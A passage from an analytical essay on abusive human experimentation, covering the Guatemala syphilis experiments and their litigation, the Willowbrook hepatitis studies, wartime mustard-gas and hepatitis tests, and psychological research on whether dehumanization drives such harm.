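The Americans depended on Guatemalan officials to do this work. According to Cutler, Carlos Salvado, who directed the psychiatric hospital, suggested infecting his patients. Carlos Tejeda, the head of the army's medical department, personally scratched soldiers' arms for the chancroid experiment. Funes and Luis Galich, who headed the health ministry, sent infected sex workers to Cutler.

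The Guatemalan officials had reasons to cooperate. The Americans built a laboratory, trained its staff, treated some patients and supplied scarce drugs. The Public Health Service later paid Funes and Salvado to follow up the subjects. When Cutler left in 1948, the prison's medical director thanked him for easing the suffering of guards and prisoners.

Contempt for poor, Indigenous or mentally ill people might explain what these men did to other Guatemalans, though contempt for foreigners cannot. But the American records contain little about what the men thought, and Guatemala did not supply the documents the Commission requested. The Commission judged that the men shared the blame, and that their cooperation did not excuse the Americans.

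### Discovery and judgement

Cutler gave his papers to the University of Pittsburgh in 1990 and died in 2003. The historian Susan Reverby found the papers there that June. She presented her findings at a conference in May 2010 and then told a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On 1 October Obama called the president of Guatemala to apologise.

The Commission concluded that the experiments violated both modern ethics and standards the researchers themselves recognised. Its strongest evidence is the 1946 article on Terre Haute, where Mahoney, Cutler and two colleagues had required volunteers to have "a thorough understanding" of the experiment's purpose and risks. The American Medical Association also published rules requiring consent in January 1947, a month before the first infections in Guatemala. The Commission accepted that research ethics was changing quickly,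 and that many doctors saw consent mainly as a defence against outside criticism. It thought those involved were blameworthy even if they had seen consent that way.

That is fair as a judgement of blame, but explaining the researchers' conduct depends on how they saw consent. If they thought that Americans had a right to be asked and Guatemalans did not, then their ranking of the two groups explains most of what they did. If they thought of consent as something that officials and newspapers forced on them, they would have dropped it wherever nobody was watching. Most of the letters fit the second explanation better. Before the work at Terre Haute began, Richards, the Surgeons General and the prison authorities all imposed conditions. In Guatemala, the approved plan mentioned volunteers, but nobody made the researchers find any.

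The victims have not won damages in the American courts. An earlier case had ruled out suing the US government, so in 2015, 774 people sued Johns Hopkins University, the Rockefeller Foundation and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb for $1 billion, as reported in Courthouse News' *Guatemalans Blame Johns Hopkins for STD Experiments*. Moore and several other members of the committee that approved the grant had worked at Hopkins.

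A judge allowed the case to continue in 2019, but the district court rejected the claims in 2022. Dechert (2022), the law firm that defended the Rockefeller Foundation, quotes the court as finding too little evidence that the foundation was responsible. A federal appeals court upheld that decision on 20 March 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Rockefeller Foundation Not Liable for Human Syphilis Experiments* (2024) reports the court's reasoning that the foundation had not taken part directly and had not controlled the actions of one of its officials who worked on the experiments. *Victims Again*, a commentary on the case, treats the ruling as the end of the litigation, nine years after the suit began.

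## The Willowbrook hepatitis studies

Saul Krugman, a paediatrician at New York University, infected disabled children with hepatitis at Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island in New York. Unlike John Cutler in his infection experiments in Guatemala, Krugman asked the children's parents for permission first and published his results in leading medical journals. In Krugman (1986), *The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited*, he wrote that he was as convinced as ever that the work had been ethical.

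The study ran from 1956 to 1972, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Responsible Conduct Research*. Krugman's colleague Robert Ward led it for the first two years. More than 700 children took part, according to the Education Development Center's teaching module *Willowbrook Hepatitis Experiments* (2009), but the researchers did not deliberately infect all of them. *Infectious Hepatitis* (Krugman, Giles and Hammond, 1967) reported that about 250 children had been given hepatitis artificially by then, and the experiments continued for another five years.

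### An institution for 3,000 children

New York built Willowbrook for 3,000 residents. By 1955 it held more than 4,000, and later more than 6,000, of whom 60% were not toilet trained and 64% could not feed themselves. Jack Hammond, the director, told state legislators that at night his staff practically had to climb over beds to reach the children.

One form of hepatitis, a viral infection of the liver, passes from faeces to the mouth, so it spread easily at Willowbrook. By the early 1950s, about 25 in every 1,000 children and 40 in every 1,000 adults there developed jaundice from it each year. Blood tests in 1955 showed that many more children were infected without turning yellow.

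Krugman blamed society for the crowding. In the 1940s Governor Thomas Dewey had argued for the institution on behalf of "feeble minded" children "who never can become members of society", though he also wanted the state to treat them with tenderness. Hammond later wrote to about 5,000 parents asking whether they would discuss taking their child home. Only 24 replied, and two children left.

The medical papers give little idea of what the wards were like. In The New York Review of Books in 2024, the bioethicist Carl Elliott describes a 1972 documentary that shows naked children, smeared with faeces, rocking on concrete floors. Michael Wilkins, a doctor at Willowbrook, said that one attendant looked after all 60 children in his building.

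### How the researchers infected the children

The early trials tested gamma globulin, a blood product that contains antibodies. The researchers gave it to some of the children already at Willowbrook and compared them with others who went without. They then gave it to a group of new arrivals aged five to ten, and fed some of them virus from the faeces of infected patients, in doses they expected to cause jaundice in half of those who swallowed it. They hoped the antibodies would keep the illness mild while the infection produced lasting immunity.

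Later subjects, aged three to ten, went directly into an isolation unit with room for 16. In September 1964 the team fed 11 of 13 new arrivals a mixture of serum from 27 infected children, and ten developed hepatitis. Six months later the team injected ten of the 13 with the same mixture to study second attacks, and four developed hepatitis a second time.

The main discovery came from the blood of one of those four, identified in the paper only as "Mir". The team had stored samples taken just before each of the child's two attacks. They called serum from before the first attack MS-1 and serum from before the second MS-2, and injected them into separate groups of new arrivals. MS-1 took 31 to 38 days to affect the liver and spread to all six uninjected children living with the group. MS-2 took 41 to 69 days and spread to two of five. The team then injected 16 of these children with MS-1. The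 eight who had received it before showed no hepatitis, while all eight from the MS-2 group developed it.

MS-1 and MS-2 were separate diseases, now called hepatitis A and hepatitis B, and having one did not protect a child from the other. Wartime researchers had already distinguished the two, but most doctors thought that hepatitis B spread only through needles and blood. The Willowbrook team showed that it could also spread by mouth and close contact. In 1970 they reported that MS-2 serum, diluted and boiled, no longer infected anyone but still gave protection, which made it a crude forerunner of a vaccine.

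*Medical Virology of Hepatitis B* gives the Willowbrook work less credit, saying it confirmed two separate causes of hepatitis but did not produce the breakthrough the field needed. Baruch Blumberg found the first real clue to the hepatitis B virus while looking for genetic markers in blood samples from around the world.

### What the parents agreed to

In a November 1958 letter to parents, the researchers said they were studying a new way to prevent hepatitis, in which "virus is introduced and gamma globulin given later to some". They said they expected either no attack or a mild one, and possibly immunity for life. Parents who wanted their children "given the benefit of this new preventive" could sign a form. The Education Development Center reproduces the letter from *The Willowbrook Wars* by David and Sheila Rothman.

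A careful reader could work out that the child would receive a virus. But the researchers did not say plainly that they meant to give the child hepatitis, where the virus came from, or that there was any risk.

The consent procedure later improved. A social worker interviewed the parents, who then toured the unit in groups of six to eight. They could ask questions and consult their own doctors before giving their answer about two weeks later, and they could withdraw at any time. Krugman never used wards of the state, although the director could legally have signed for them. Paul Ramsey, a theologian and one of the sternest critics of the studies, thought the team had handled consent very well apart from one episode. *The Willowbrook Letters* (Goldby, Krugman and colleagues, 1971) includes his chapter alongside letters to *The Lancet*.

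In late 1964, Willowbrook was so full that it stopped admitting children. Hammond sent applicants a form letter saying that their child was on a waiting list. The hepatitis unit had its own beds and kept admitting children, so those parents received a second letter offering a place if they volunteered their child for the research. Some families apparently received it only a week after the first. Ramsey accepted that nobody had planned the timing, but he thought these parents were under far more pressure than prisoners promised parole by researchers.

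Some parents may have felt that pressure at other times too. Mead Jasperse and Kelly cite a history of Willowbrook that gives reason to think parents believed consent would move their child to the top of the waiting list. One argument the Education Development Center lists on Krugman's side is that a specialised facility may require people to take part in research as a condition of entry. That argument is less persuasive because the families had nowhere else to go.

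### Krugman's defence

In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, included Willowbrook in his article on ethically doubtful research. He wrote that nobody had a right to risk injuring one person for the benefit of others. He also wrote that it was not known whether the parents had heard about the risks, according to *Unethical Experiments On Children* (The Press, 1966). The studies attracted little attention until 1971, when Stephen Goldby, a British doctor, attacked them in *The Lancet* (Wilson, *The Willowbrook experiment*, 1971).

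Krugman replied that the children would have caught the same virus anyway. He said they would also be safer in his unit than on the wards, would probably have an infection too mild to notice and then become immune, and would take part only if their parents gave informed consent. Elsewhere he said that several review bodies had approved the studies.

Krugman's main argument was that most new children caught hepatitis within 6 to 12 months. Elliott reports that Joel Howell and Rodney Hayward of the University of Michigan later used Krugman's own published data to put the risk outside the study at 30 to 53%. Blood tests in the 1970s gave Krugman some support, finding signs of past infection in more than 90% of residents. Both findings could be right if many children caught the virus only after several years. In that case, the experiments gave hepatitis to some children much earlier than they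 would otherwise have caught it, and to a few who might never have caught it.

The argument is weakest for the children admitted through the second letter in 1964. If their parents had refused, these children would have stayed on the waiting list, away from Willowbrook's viruses, at least until ordinary admissions resumed.

Hepatitis B complicates the argument further. Elliott says that it was not endemic at Willowbrook, and quotes Krugman's 1986 article on the survey of 1955. Elliott seems to be wrong, because Krugman says later in the same article that stored blood samples showed both types of hepatitis had been endemic since 1956. But Krugman learned this only afterwards. He and his colleagues admitted they had not realised that the mixture they fed to children in September 1964 contained both viruses.

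If infection was inevitable, it was because of the crowding. Ramsey suggested housing new arrivals elsewhere and clearing the infection one building at a time. David Rothman's *Were Tuskegee & Willowbrook 'studies in nature'?* examines when a researcher can claim to be only observing a natural process. Krugman could hardly claim that, since he was giving children the virus himself and blamed society for the conditions that spread it. He answered that doctors were not qualified to solve society's problems. That reasonably answers the charge that he should have emptied the wards, but it does not justify infecting anyone. Goldby thought a paediatrician in that position had a duty to improve the situation, "not to turn it to his advantage".

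The unit was probably safer than the wards, where a measles epidemic killed 60 children in 1960. But the researchers could have provided the clean beds and extra nurses without infecting the children. The protection was also temporary, because children moved to an ordinary ward when their part in the research ended.

Krugman's claim that the disease was mild in children holds for hepatitis A. Most of his subjects had no symptoms, and they gained weight. The danger of hepatitis B comes later, when chronic infection can lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer, and children are at greater risk than adults. Elliott cites US government figures in which about 30% of infected children develop chronic hepatitis, against 2–6% of adults. Cohen (2023), in *Dangerous Medicine*, a review of Sydney Halpern's book on American hepatitis experiments, writes that the researchers did not fully understand these consequences.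 But they knew they had little experience with MS-2. They added gamma globulin as a precaution in the first trial in which they fed it to children, but left it out of the next, which they ran to confirm the result.

Goldby argued that parental consent was irrelevant, because nobody may experiment on a child who cannot benefit. Krugman answered that his subjects did benefit, by becoming immune. Some did become immune, but infection with one type of hepatitis did not protect them against the other.

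The last point was official approval, which the proposal received in 1956 from the university's medical faculty, two state departments and the Armed Forces Epidemiological Board. The Board was not impartial, since it also supported the research for 25 years. Krugman's team said they followed the World Medical Association's draft code of ethics and quoted its rule against using institutionalised children who were "not under the care of relatives". They seem to have thought that a parent's signature met this condition. Goldby pointed to another clause in the same draft, which barred experiments done purely for knowledge on people in "hospitals for mental defectives". The Nuremberg Code was little help because, as White notes, it did not address children.

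### Whether the children's disability mattered

Willowbrook is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the claim that researchers abuse people who have been excluded from moral concern. Krugman worked in the open, and nobody involved denied that the children were human. He believed he was helping them, and in one respect he clearly did, because his team's trials of a measles vaccine ended the epidemics. In 1967 a local parents' association gave the team a plaque for humanitarian research. According to Ramsey, the team had already argued in articles of 1958 and 1959 that the children were exposed to hepatitis anyway, so the argument was not invented after the fact.

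Krugman wrote that he chose Willowbrook because hepatitis was common there, and that the children's disability mattered only because it was why society had put them there. This is a significant concession, because he would have had neither the epidemic nor the subjects if New York had not set these children apart and then crowded them together.

Krugman could also have asked the nearly 1,000 adults who worked at Willowbrook. They were exposed to the same virus and able to consent, but Ramsey found no mention of any attempt to enlist them. Krugman had a medical reason for choosing children, since hepatitis A is worse in adults, but that reason would apply equally to children without disabilities. Ramsey asked whether doctors would have accepted the epidemic so readily in "an orphanage for normal children", though he had no such orphanage to compare. Researchers elsewhere gave hepatitis to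 prisoners and conscientious objectors, so subjects were not always chosen for a disability, but all of them lived in institutions too.

The staff also began receiving routine gamma globulin before the children did. This may be because hepatitis was more dangerous to adults, but employees could also complain or leave. The children depended on their parents, whose protection was weak largely because they knew little about conditions on the wards and badly needed the places. In 1972, after Wilkins had helped some parents organise and television had shown the wards, parents sued. Three years later the state had to agree to create homes for the residents outside the institution.

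Krugman's team probably noticed the children's suffering. They examined the children every day, took blood at least weekly and recorded vomiting and loss of appetite. Elliott finds it hard to understand how anyone could visit Willowbrook and see a research opportunity rather than a moral atrocity. Krugman seems to have seen both, since he called the situation "intolerable" and did his research there anyway. Elliott writes that nobody tracked subjects' health after the American hepatitis studies ended, when chronic disease might have appeared. This was true of the prisoners as well as the children, so disability alone cannot explain the lack of follow-up.

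## What the cases show when compared

The researcher at Willowbrook had parental consent, published openly and believed he was helping, so the case has little in common with Unit 731. Any feature the two share is worth examining closely.

| Programme | How others classed the subjects | Which came first | Who had custody | What researchers called them | Hidden? | Usual excuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
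| Nazi experiments | By race, nationality or disability; as criminals or resisters | Racial and disability laws from 1933; most research from 1942 | SS; psychiatric institutions | "Professional criminals"; "human material" in one translation | From the public, but not from military doctors | Condemned to die anyway |
| Unit 731 | As bandits, spies or resisters, mostly Chinese | Bandit law in 1932; experiments from about 1933; "logs" probably later | Military police, then the unit | "Logs", numbers; "apes" in print | Yes | Due for execution anyway |
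| Tuskegee | As Black, poor and ignorant | Racial beliefs, by decades | Nobody; the men lived at home | "Patients"; a racial slur in letters | Results published; purpose hidden from the men | Would never have had treatment anyway |
| Guatemala | As prisoners, psychiatric patients, soldiers or sex workers; many prisoners were Indigenous | The classification | Prison, hospital and army | "Human volunteers" in committee minutes | Yes | Patients received drugs and care |
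| Willowbrook | As intellectually disabled | The classification | State school | Children, or codes such as "Mir" | No | Would have caught hepatitis anyway |

In every programme except Guatemala, researchers said that the subjects would have come to the same harm anyway. This excuse only works for people whose prospects are already bad, and the subjects' prospects were bad partly because of other people's decisions. The SS had imprisoned the Polish women, the Japanese police meant to execute their captives, and New York had crowded the children together. A doctor could not have used this excuse for experimenting on a healthy office worker in Munich. Ranking some people as lesser can therefore give a researcher an excuse even if he doesn't share the contempt behind the ranking.

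As far as the surviving records show, only Unit 731's staff had a regular dehumanizing nickname for their subjects. Elsewhere, misleading words sometimes raised the subjects' standing, so a historian who searched only for insults would miss them. Carl Elliott gives an example in The New York Review of Books, reviewing the historian Sydney Halpern's book on American hepatitis experiments. In 1942 a Public Health Service team under John Oliphant gave contaminated vaccine to 303 inmates of a Virginia institution for people with epilepsy and intellectual disabilities, and 44 developed hepatitis B. Oliphant's publications called the inmates "volunteers" and left out their disabilities.

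### What five abuses cannot show

The five programmes can't show that ranking people made abuse more likely, because they were chosen for involving both. Suppose a country has 200 closed institutions for people it looks down on and 40 for people it respects, such as army barracks. Abusive research happens in five of the 200 and one of the 40. The rate is 2.5% in both groups, so ranking makes no difference to the risk of abuse. Yet five of the six scandals involve people the country looks down on, and someone who studied only the scandals would probably conclude that contempt caused the abuse.

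Relying on well-known cases adds another bias. Halpern counts more than 3,700 subjects in thirty years of hepatitis experiments, but Elliott notes that only Willowbrook is widely remembered. PBS NewsHour's *Medical Experiments Conducted on U.S. Prisoners, Patients* (2011) describes an Associated Press review that found 40 ethically dubious American experiments, most of them 40 to 80 years old. If the public finds the abuse of disabled children more shocking than the abuse of soldiers, the best-known cases will exaggerate how much ranking people as lesser contributes to research abuse.

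### Soldiers in the gas chambers

During the Second World War, the US military tested mustard agents and lewisite, poisons that burn the skin, eyes and lungs, on more than 60,000 of its own servicemen. At least 4,000 of these men took part in the harsher tests, in gas chambers or on contaminated ground. The figures come from the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993), an inquiry that the Department of Veterans Affairs requested after some of the men sought compensation.

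The chamber tests measured how long chemically treated clothing would protect a man. Staff put men in gas masks and treated suits and kept them in the chamber for one to four hours, usually at 90°F. The men then wore the suits for another 4 to 24 hours, and returned to the chamber every day or every other day until their skin turned moderately or intensely red. In another set of trials, most of the men wore ordinary uniforms with only small pieces of treated clothing. In one series, 13 of 24 men developed severe crusted lesions on the scrotum. The Institute of Medicine reports that such injuries took up to a month to heal.

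Many of the men said they had volunteered to "test summer clothing" in exchange for extra leave, and learned about the gas only when they arrived. Some who fell ill said they were threatened with court martial if they refused to go back into the chamber. The Institute of Medicine found that a Naval Research Laboratory report advised staff to deal with men suspected of faking illness by "minimizing their symptoms and sending them into the chamber".

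The vast majority of the men in the chambers were white, but race determined who entered some of the tests. The medical historian Susan Smith identifies at least nine race-based projects in *Mustard Gas and American Race-Based Human Experimentation in World War II* (2008). NPR, the American public broadcaster, later traced some of the subjects, as reported in MPR News' *Secret World War II chemical experiments tested troops by race* (2015). Rollins Edwards, a Black soldier, recalled hearing that the tests would show what the gases did to "black skins". Researchers used Japanese American soldiers as stand-ins for the enemy and also singled out Puerto Ricans. They exposed white soldiers too, as the comparison group.

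Smith suggests the scientists were looking for men with more resistant skin, who could fight at the front while white soldiers stayed back. That is plausible, but NPR could not obtain hundreds of pages of documents that might confirm the motive.

The ranking therefore influenced who took part in particular tests, and perhaps what the tests were for. But the armed forces also deceived and injured white men whom nobody had classed as inferior. These men were not free to refuse an order, and in that respect they resemble Cole, the prisoner whom Dr Marsh harmed despite respecting him.

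Tests at Camp Sibert in Alabama stopped because too few men were willing to take part. The official explanation was that commanding officers discouraged their men from joining because they did not want to replace them. A historian of the programme who had been at the camp suspected that the scars on returning men had put the others off. If the official explanation is right, the officers protected the men because they needed soldiers, whatever they thought of the men's rights.

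Still, the soldiers fared much better than the prisoners at Pingfang. They usually had masks, a medical officer was supposed to approve each man's entry, and nobody planned their deaths. When researchers expected an experiment to kill, they mostly used captives whom the authorities had already classed as enemies or criminals, or had marked for death. Hirakawa, the Unit 731 assistant, may be an exception. Classification may therefore influence how far researchers go more than whether they start.

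### Radiation subjects and Beecher's patients

American radiation researchers experimented on many kinds of people. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Eugene Saenger ran Pentagon-funded experiments on low-income cancer patients at the University of Cincinnati, some of whom died, according to Elliott. A list published by Relias Media includes a 1953 Atomic Energy Commission study of radioactive iodine in newborns and pregnant women.

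The bibliography of the textbook chapter *Human Experimentation and Research* lists a Massachusetts inquiry into the use of radioactive materials on residents of state institutions, and a 1997 *British Medical Journal* item headed "U.S. admits radiation experiments on 20000 veterans". The headline gives the number of veterans, but not how many were harmed or what they had agreed to.

The subjects of radiation research included veterans and pregnant women, who are not despised groups as such, so the research evidently did not depend on using a despised group. Poor patients and people in institutions were also subjects, but without comparable figures for each group, nobody can say whether they ran a greater risk.

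Henry Beecher's 1966 article is better evidence about researchers than about rank. He criticised 22 studies that respected investigators had published in prestigious journals, and Salhia and Olaiya say that the faults included missing consent and increased risk. His sixteenth example was Willowbrook, so the list is not fully independent of the five cases. Beecher also chose studies for their faults, so his list cannot show how often abuse occurred among people of different ranks. The list is still evidence against blaming the abuse on a few notorious institutions. Researchers can also choose hospital patients for convenience, without thinking them inferior. The experiments in the Associated Press review included injections of cancer cells into chronically ill people at a New York hospital.

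### Objectors, prisoners and patients in the hepatitis programme

The American hepatitis experiments allow a comparison within one programme, because researchers infected several kinds of people with the same diseases. More than 800 of the subjects were children, and up to 25% were African American. *Back to WHAT?* describes the Willowbrook children as predominantly African American and Puerto Rican. If that is right, race as well as disability may have mattered at Willowbrook.

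Another review of Halpern's book, *Dangerous Medicine by Sydney A. Halpern*, says that most subjects in the wartime studies were conscientious objectors, who refused to fight and did civilian service instead. Conscientious objectors also took part in wartime typhus research (Bateman-House, 2009, *Men of Peace and the Search for the Perfect Pesticide*).

In February 1945, scientists in New Haven, Connecticut, told 27 conscientious objectors about the symptoms of hepatitis and put the death rate at about one in a thousand. The consent form, which released the army and the researchers from liability, made the men uneasy, but none withdrew. Doctors then gave them the virus by injection or in a chocolate shake. A second round began in July with more virulent strains. It made ten men very ill, and a few needed feeding tubes. All of them recovered, according to The Hastings Center's *They Volunteered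 to Get Hepatitis*. In a reply published with that essay, Halpern adds that objectors could choose from more than 150 camps, had to apply to the research units, and were not always accepted.

Cohen explains that people saw conscientious objectors and prisoners as failing in their duty as Americans, and therefore as obliged to volunteer for research that risked their health. This disapproval put pressure on the objectors, but the scientists still explained the experiment and let them refuse, much as the Terre Haute researchers did with prisoners.

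Psychiatric patients had less protection. Joseph Stokes, who began infecting inmates of Trenton Psychiatric Hospital in 1944, advised officials to treat the work as a war secret. Objectors working there as attendants and technicians complained to the hospital in 1945, but the studies continued for eight more years. The objectors at New Haven also protested when they learned about such experiments, because they believed the patients and prisoners could not have given meaningful consent.

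After the war the researchers relied almost entirely on people in institutions, presumably in part because objectors were no longer available. Between 1946 and 1954 they used more than three times as many subjects as during the war. In the early 1950s they injected prisoners with blood products they had tried to sterilise. Elliott reports three deaths from these tests, while the other review reports four.

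### Despised captives whom researchers left alone

Cases in which people were despised and confined but not subjected to abusive research are hard to find, because experiments that nobody proposed leave no records. The early years of the Nazi regime come close. The regime held despised prisoners in camps from 1933, but the research that Weindling and colleagues traced stayed sporadic until the war. Before then, the air force had not sought to study altitude and cold on prisoners, and Himmler had not opened the camps to its researchers.

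Even at the peak, experimenters used only a small fraction of the people in SS custody. The SS starved, worked and murdered the others in enormous numbers. It held its prisoners in contempt throughout, but contempt did not by itself lead to medical research.

A more doubtful example comes from the United States, which confined Japanese American families in internment camps while its scientists were studying how mustard gas affected people of Japanese descent. The MPR News report describes tests on soldiers and mentions none on internees. This is weak evidence that internees were not tested, because the investigation was about soldiers. If scientists did not test on internees, it may be because soldiers were already under orders and the army could punish them for talking.

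In Guatemala, Cutler's team apparently did not infect the children whose blood it tested, although the children were less able to resist than the prisoners. The researchers may have had scruples, or they may have needed uninfected children to check whether the blood tests gave false results.

### The rival explanations

Captivity explains more of these abuses than anything else. It applies to four of the five programmes, to the soldiers and to nearly all the hepatitis subjects. It requires that people first be legally classed as prisoners, confined patients or soldiers under orders, but it does not require contempt for them.

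Convenience can lead to abuse even when the subjects are not confined. *Before thalidomide*, a paper about the German doctor Heinrich Mückter, describes Polish workers who let lice feed on them so that an institute could make typhus vaccine. Mückter's report shows that the institute tried to immunise them against another disease, trench fever, solely to avoid losing production. The paper concludes that the institute treated the workers as a cheap and interchangeable resource. Contempt for Poles probably made this easier, but an employer can want to avoid lost production without believing any theory of race.

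War helped supply captives and urgent research questions, but the abuses did not require it. The Tuskegee study began in peacetime, and the hepatitis programme grew after 1945. The army's later chemical research, mostly at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, used about 6,700 people between 1950 and 1975, by the Institute of Medicine's count. War can begin without one group already ranking another as lesser, but it can create such a ranking by turning foreigners into enemies.

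Researchers can also be ambitious without classing anyone as lesser. Ambition helps explain why few researchers refused or stopped, as Tsuchiya argues about Japan. The Willowbrook study did not stop Krugman's peers from electing him president of the American Pediatric Society in 1972, the year the study ended. But ambition alone cannot explain the abuse, because nearly every scientist has a career to think about and most never deliberately infect anyone. It also doesn't explain why a researcher picks one group of subjects over another, unless one group is easier to use.

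Secrecy cannot be essential to research abuse, since the Tuskegee and Willowbrook researchers published their results. It mainly helps the abuse last and keeps victims from getting help afterwards. Some mustard gas veterans denied their exposure even to their own doctors because they feared prison. Officials can use this fear to silence people of any rank, though it is easier when nobody would believe the victims.

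A lack of rules can explain why an experiment was possible. It can explain why researchers chose particular people only if the rules protected some groups and left out others, and only then does the explanation depend on how people were classified. Germany's 1931 circular covered everyone, but it still failed. No country has officially adopted the Nuremberg Code as law, according to *Evolution of informed consent in research*. Smith notes that the US Army adopted a modified version in 1953 for chemical research on volunteers. However, a 1975 report by the army's inspector general found that neglect of research subjects had continued through the 1950s and 1960s.

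The belief that the gain outweighed the harm is the hardest explanation to separate from the ranking of some people as lesser. The Institute of Medicine accepted that the gas researchers thought their work would save lives, and those researchers were prepared to injure white soldiers for it. So researchers can act on this belief without classing their subjects as lesser. But anyone who weighs harm to one person against benefit to others has to decide how much that person's suffering counts, and ranking the person as lesser can make it count for less.

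The expected gain was also sometimes unrealistic. *History of Human Challenge Studies* says that much of the German and Japanese wartime research had no sound scientific rationale, despite claims that it would protect troops. Researchers who thought their subjects mattered less may have checked less carefully whether an experiment was worth doing, though overconfidence would have the same effect.

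Some hepatitis researchers avoided weighing the harm by denying that there was any. Stokes claimed that infecting people in institutions could "be of benefit to the individual himself". At New Haven, where the men could ask questions and refuse, the scientists had said that the disease might kill them.

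## Laboratory and text studies of dehumanization

The historical records can't show how much contempt contributed to the worse treatment of hepatitis subjects in institutions, because those people were also confined. Psychologists can separate the effects of contempt and confinement by changing only how they describe a victim. But they cannot let anyone do serious harm, so they study mild or imaginary harms.

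### An overheard insult

Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson published the best-known early experiment in 1975. College students believed they were supervising another group and could punish its poor decisions with electric shocks of whatever strength they chose. No one received a shock. Beforehand, some students overheard an assistant describe the group in insulting terms that likened them to animals. Others heard the assistant praise the group's human qualities, and the rest heard no description.

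The students chose the strongest shocks for people they had heard insulted and the weakest for people they had heard praised. They also chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with other students, though this mattered less than how the victims had been described. So a passing remark could change how much pain ordinary people were willing to cause, even without any history of conflict with the victims.

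The insult, however, both likened the victims to animals and gave the students a reason to dislike them. The shocks were also punishments for mistakes, whereas most research abuse is not punishment.

Bandura later treated dehumanization as one of several ways people avoid condemning themselves for harm they do. *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) also lists presenting the harm as honourable, using sanitised language, shifting responsibility, playing down the damage and blaming the victim. Most of the researchers' excuses fit these other categories, which don't require believing that the subjects are less than human. Gebhardt said he was following orders, Himmler appealed to the needs of the war, and Krugman said the disease was mild.

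### Brain responses to despised groups

Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, looked for dehumanization in brain activity, partly because people may hide their prejudices when questioned. They started from a theory that people judge social groups by warmth, or friendliness, and by competence. People tend to admire groups that seem high on both, such as the middle class. They envy the rich, who seem competent but cold, and pity elderly and disabled people, who seem warm but incompetent. Groups that seem low on both, such as homeless people and drug addicts, provoke disgust.

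Ten Princeton students looked at 48 photographs of people from eight groups while lying in a brain scanner. After each photograph, they chose which of four emotions they felt most. The researchers compared activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during each type of photograph with its activity while the students looked at a cross on a blank screen. This region, behind the forehead, is usually more active when people think about a person than about an object.

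The region responded clearly to photographs of groups that students admired, envied or pitied. Its response to photographs of homeless people and drug addicts did not reach the researchers' threshold. Those photographs instead activated two regions associated with disgust and fear. Another 12 students looked at objects, and the disgusting ones, including vomit and an overflowing toilet, did not activate the region either.

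The study is weaker than its title suggests. Its sample was very small, at ten people, and the despised groups did produce some activity, though it was not statistically significant. Harris and Fiske found this response when they looked at the area that had responded to the other groups. It was the smallest of the four, but its peak would have passed the more lenient threshold that psychologists often use. The pitied groups also did not produce more activity than the other groups combined. Harris and Fiske acknowledge that the region is involved in more than thinking about people.

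A follow-up, *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, reports the weaker response again. Neither result shows that the students believed a homeless man had no mind, or that they would have hurt him. The region did respond to photographs of disabled people, who elicited pity, and this fits poorly with the idea that people see disabled children, such as those at Willowbrook, as objects.

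Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) used brain scans to test whether calling a group less than human is just a strong way of expressing dislike. Participants rated ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats, on dehumanization, dislike, how different the group was from themselves and how alike its members were. Brain activity during the dehumanization ratings differed from activity during the other ratings. This is some evidence that dehumanization and dislike are distinct judgements, but it does not show which of them would lead someone to do harm.

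### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, distinguish harm that people do for gain from harm they think the victim deserves. They argue that someone who wants revenge needs a victim who can feel and understand the punishment, so denying that the victim has a mind would defeat the purpose. Someone who only wants money doesn't need this, and may find it easier to harm a victim who seems to feel less.

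This is the experimental work that bears most directly on research abuse, which is mostly harm for gain. The team's own examples of harm for gain include experimenting on animals.

Rai and his colleagues avoided the problem with the overheard insult by defining dehumanization narrowly, as crediting someone with less ability to plan, feel pain, or have emotions such as love and anger. They recruited Americans online and paid each 25 cents.

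| Experiment | People | What the researchers measured | Harm for gain | Harm seen as deserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 187 | Correlation between approving of the harm and crediting the victims with a mind | −0.39 (sweatshops and animal experiments) | −0.01 (executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers) |
| 2 | 101 | The same correlation, for drone strikes | −0.34 (killing civilians) | 0.11 (killing terrorists) |
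| 3 | 363 | Willingness to break a stranger's thumb, from 1 to 7 | 4.64 for "a man"; 3.90 for "John" | 4.04 for "a man"; 4.13 for "John" |
| 4 | 352 | Mind credited to a stranger, from 1 to 5 | 3.91 after imagining harm; 4.46 without | 3.98 after imagining harm; 3.78 without |
| 5 | 362 | The same, with the stranger asleep | 2.99 after imagining harm; 2.85 without | 3.60 after imagining harm; 2.98 without |

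In the first two experiments, people who saw less of a mind in the victims were more likely to approve of harming them for gain, but no more likely to approve of harm they saw as deserved. This is only a correlation, and some people may have approved of animal experiments first and then rated the animals' minds to match.

The third experiment tested cause and effect. Participants imagined that they could anonymously break a man's thumb, either for $2 million or to punish him for recruiting poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was John, aged 29, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. The fuller description made people less willing to hurt him for money but did not affect their willingness to punish him. The difference between these two effects fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p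 = 0.086), so this experiment is weaker evidence for the title's claim than the paper's summary implies.

Also, participants simply knew nothing about the "dehumanized" man in the experiment, and nobody called him an animal. This is more like the numbers Unit 731 gave its prisoners, or the code "Mir" in the Willowbrook paper, than like calling someone vermin. If the result holds, an ordinary habit such as replacing names with codes could make harm a little easier, even though researchers also use codes to protect patients' privacy.

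The fourth experiment reversed the order. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 afterwards credited the stranger with less of a mind than did participants who had not imagined it. Those who imagined the pinprick as punishment for an evil person did not show this effect. The paper therefore contains evidence that denying someone a mind makes it easier to harm them for gain, and that thinking about such harm leads people to deny the victim a mind. The evidence for the second effect is statistically stronger.

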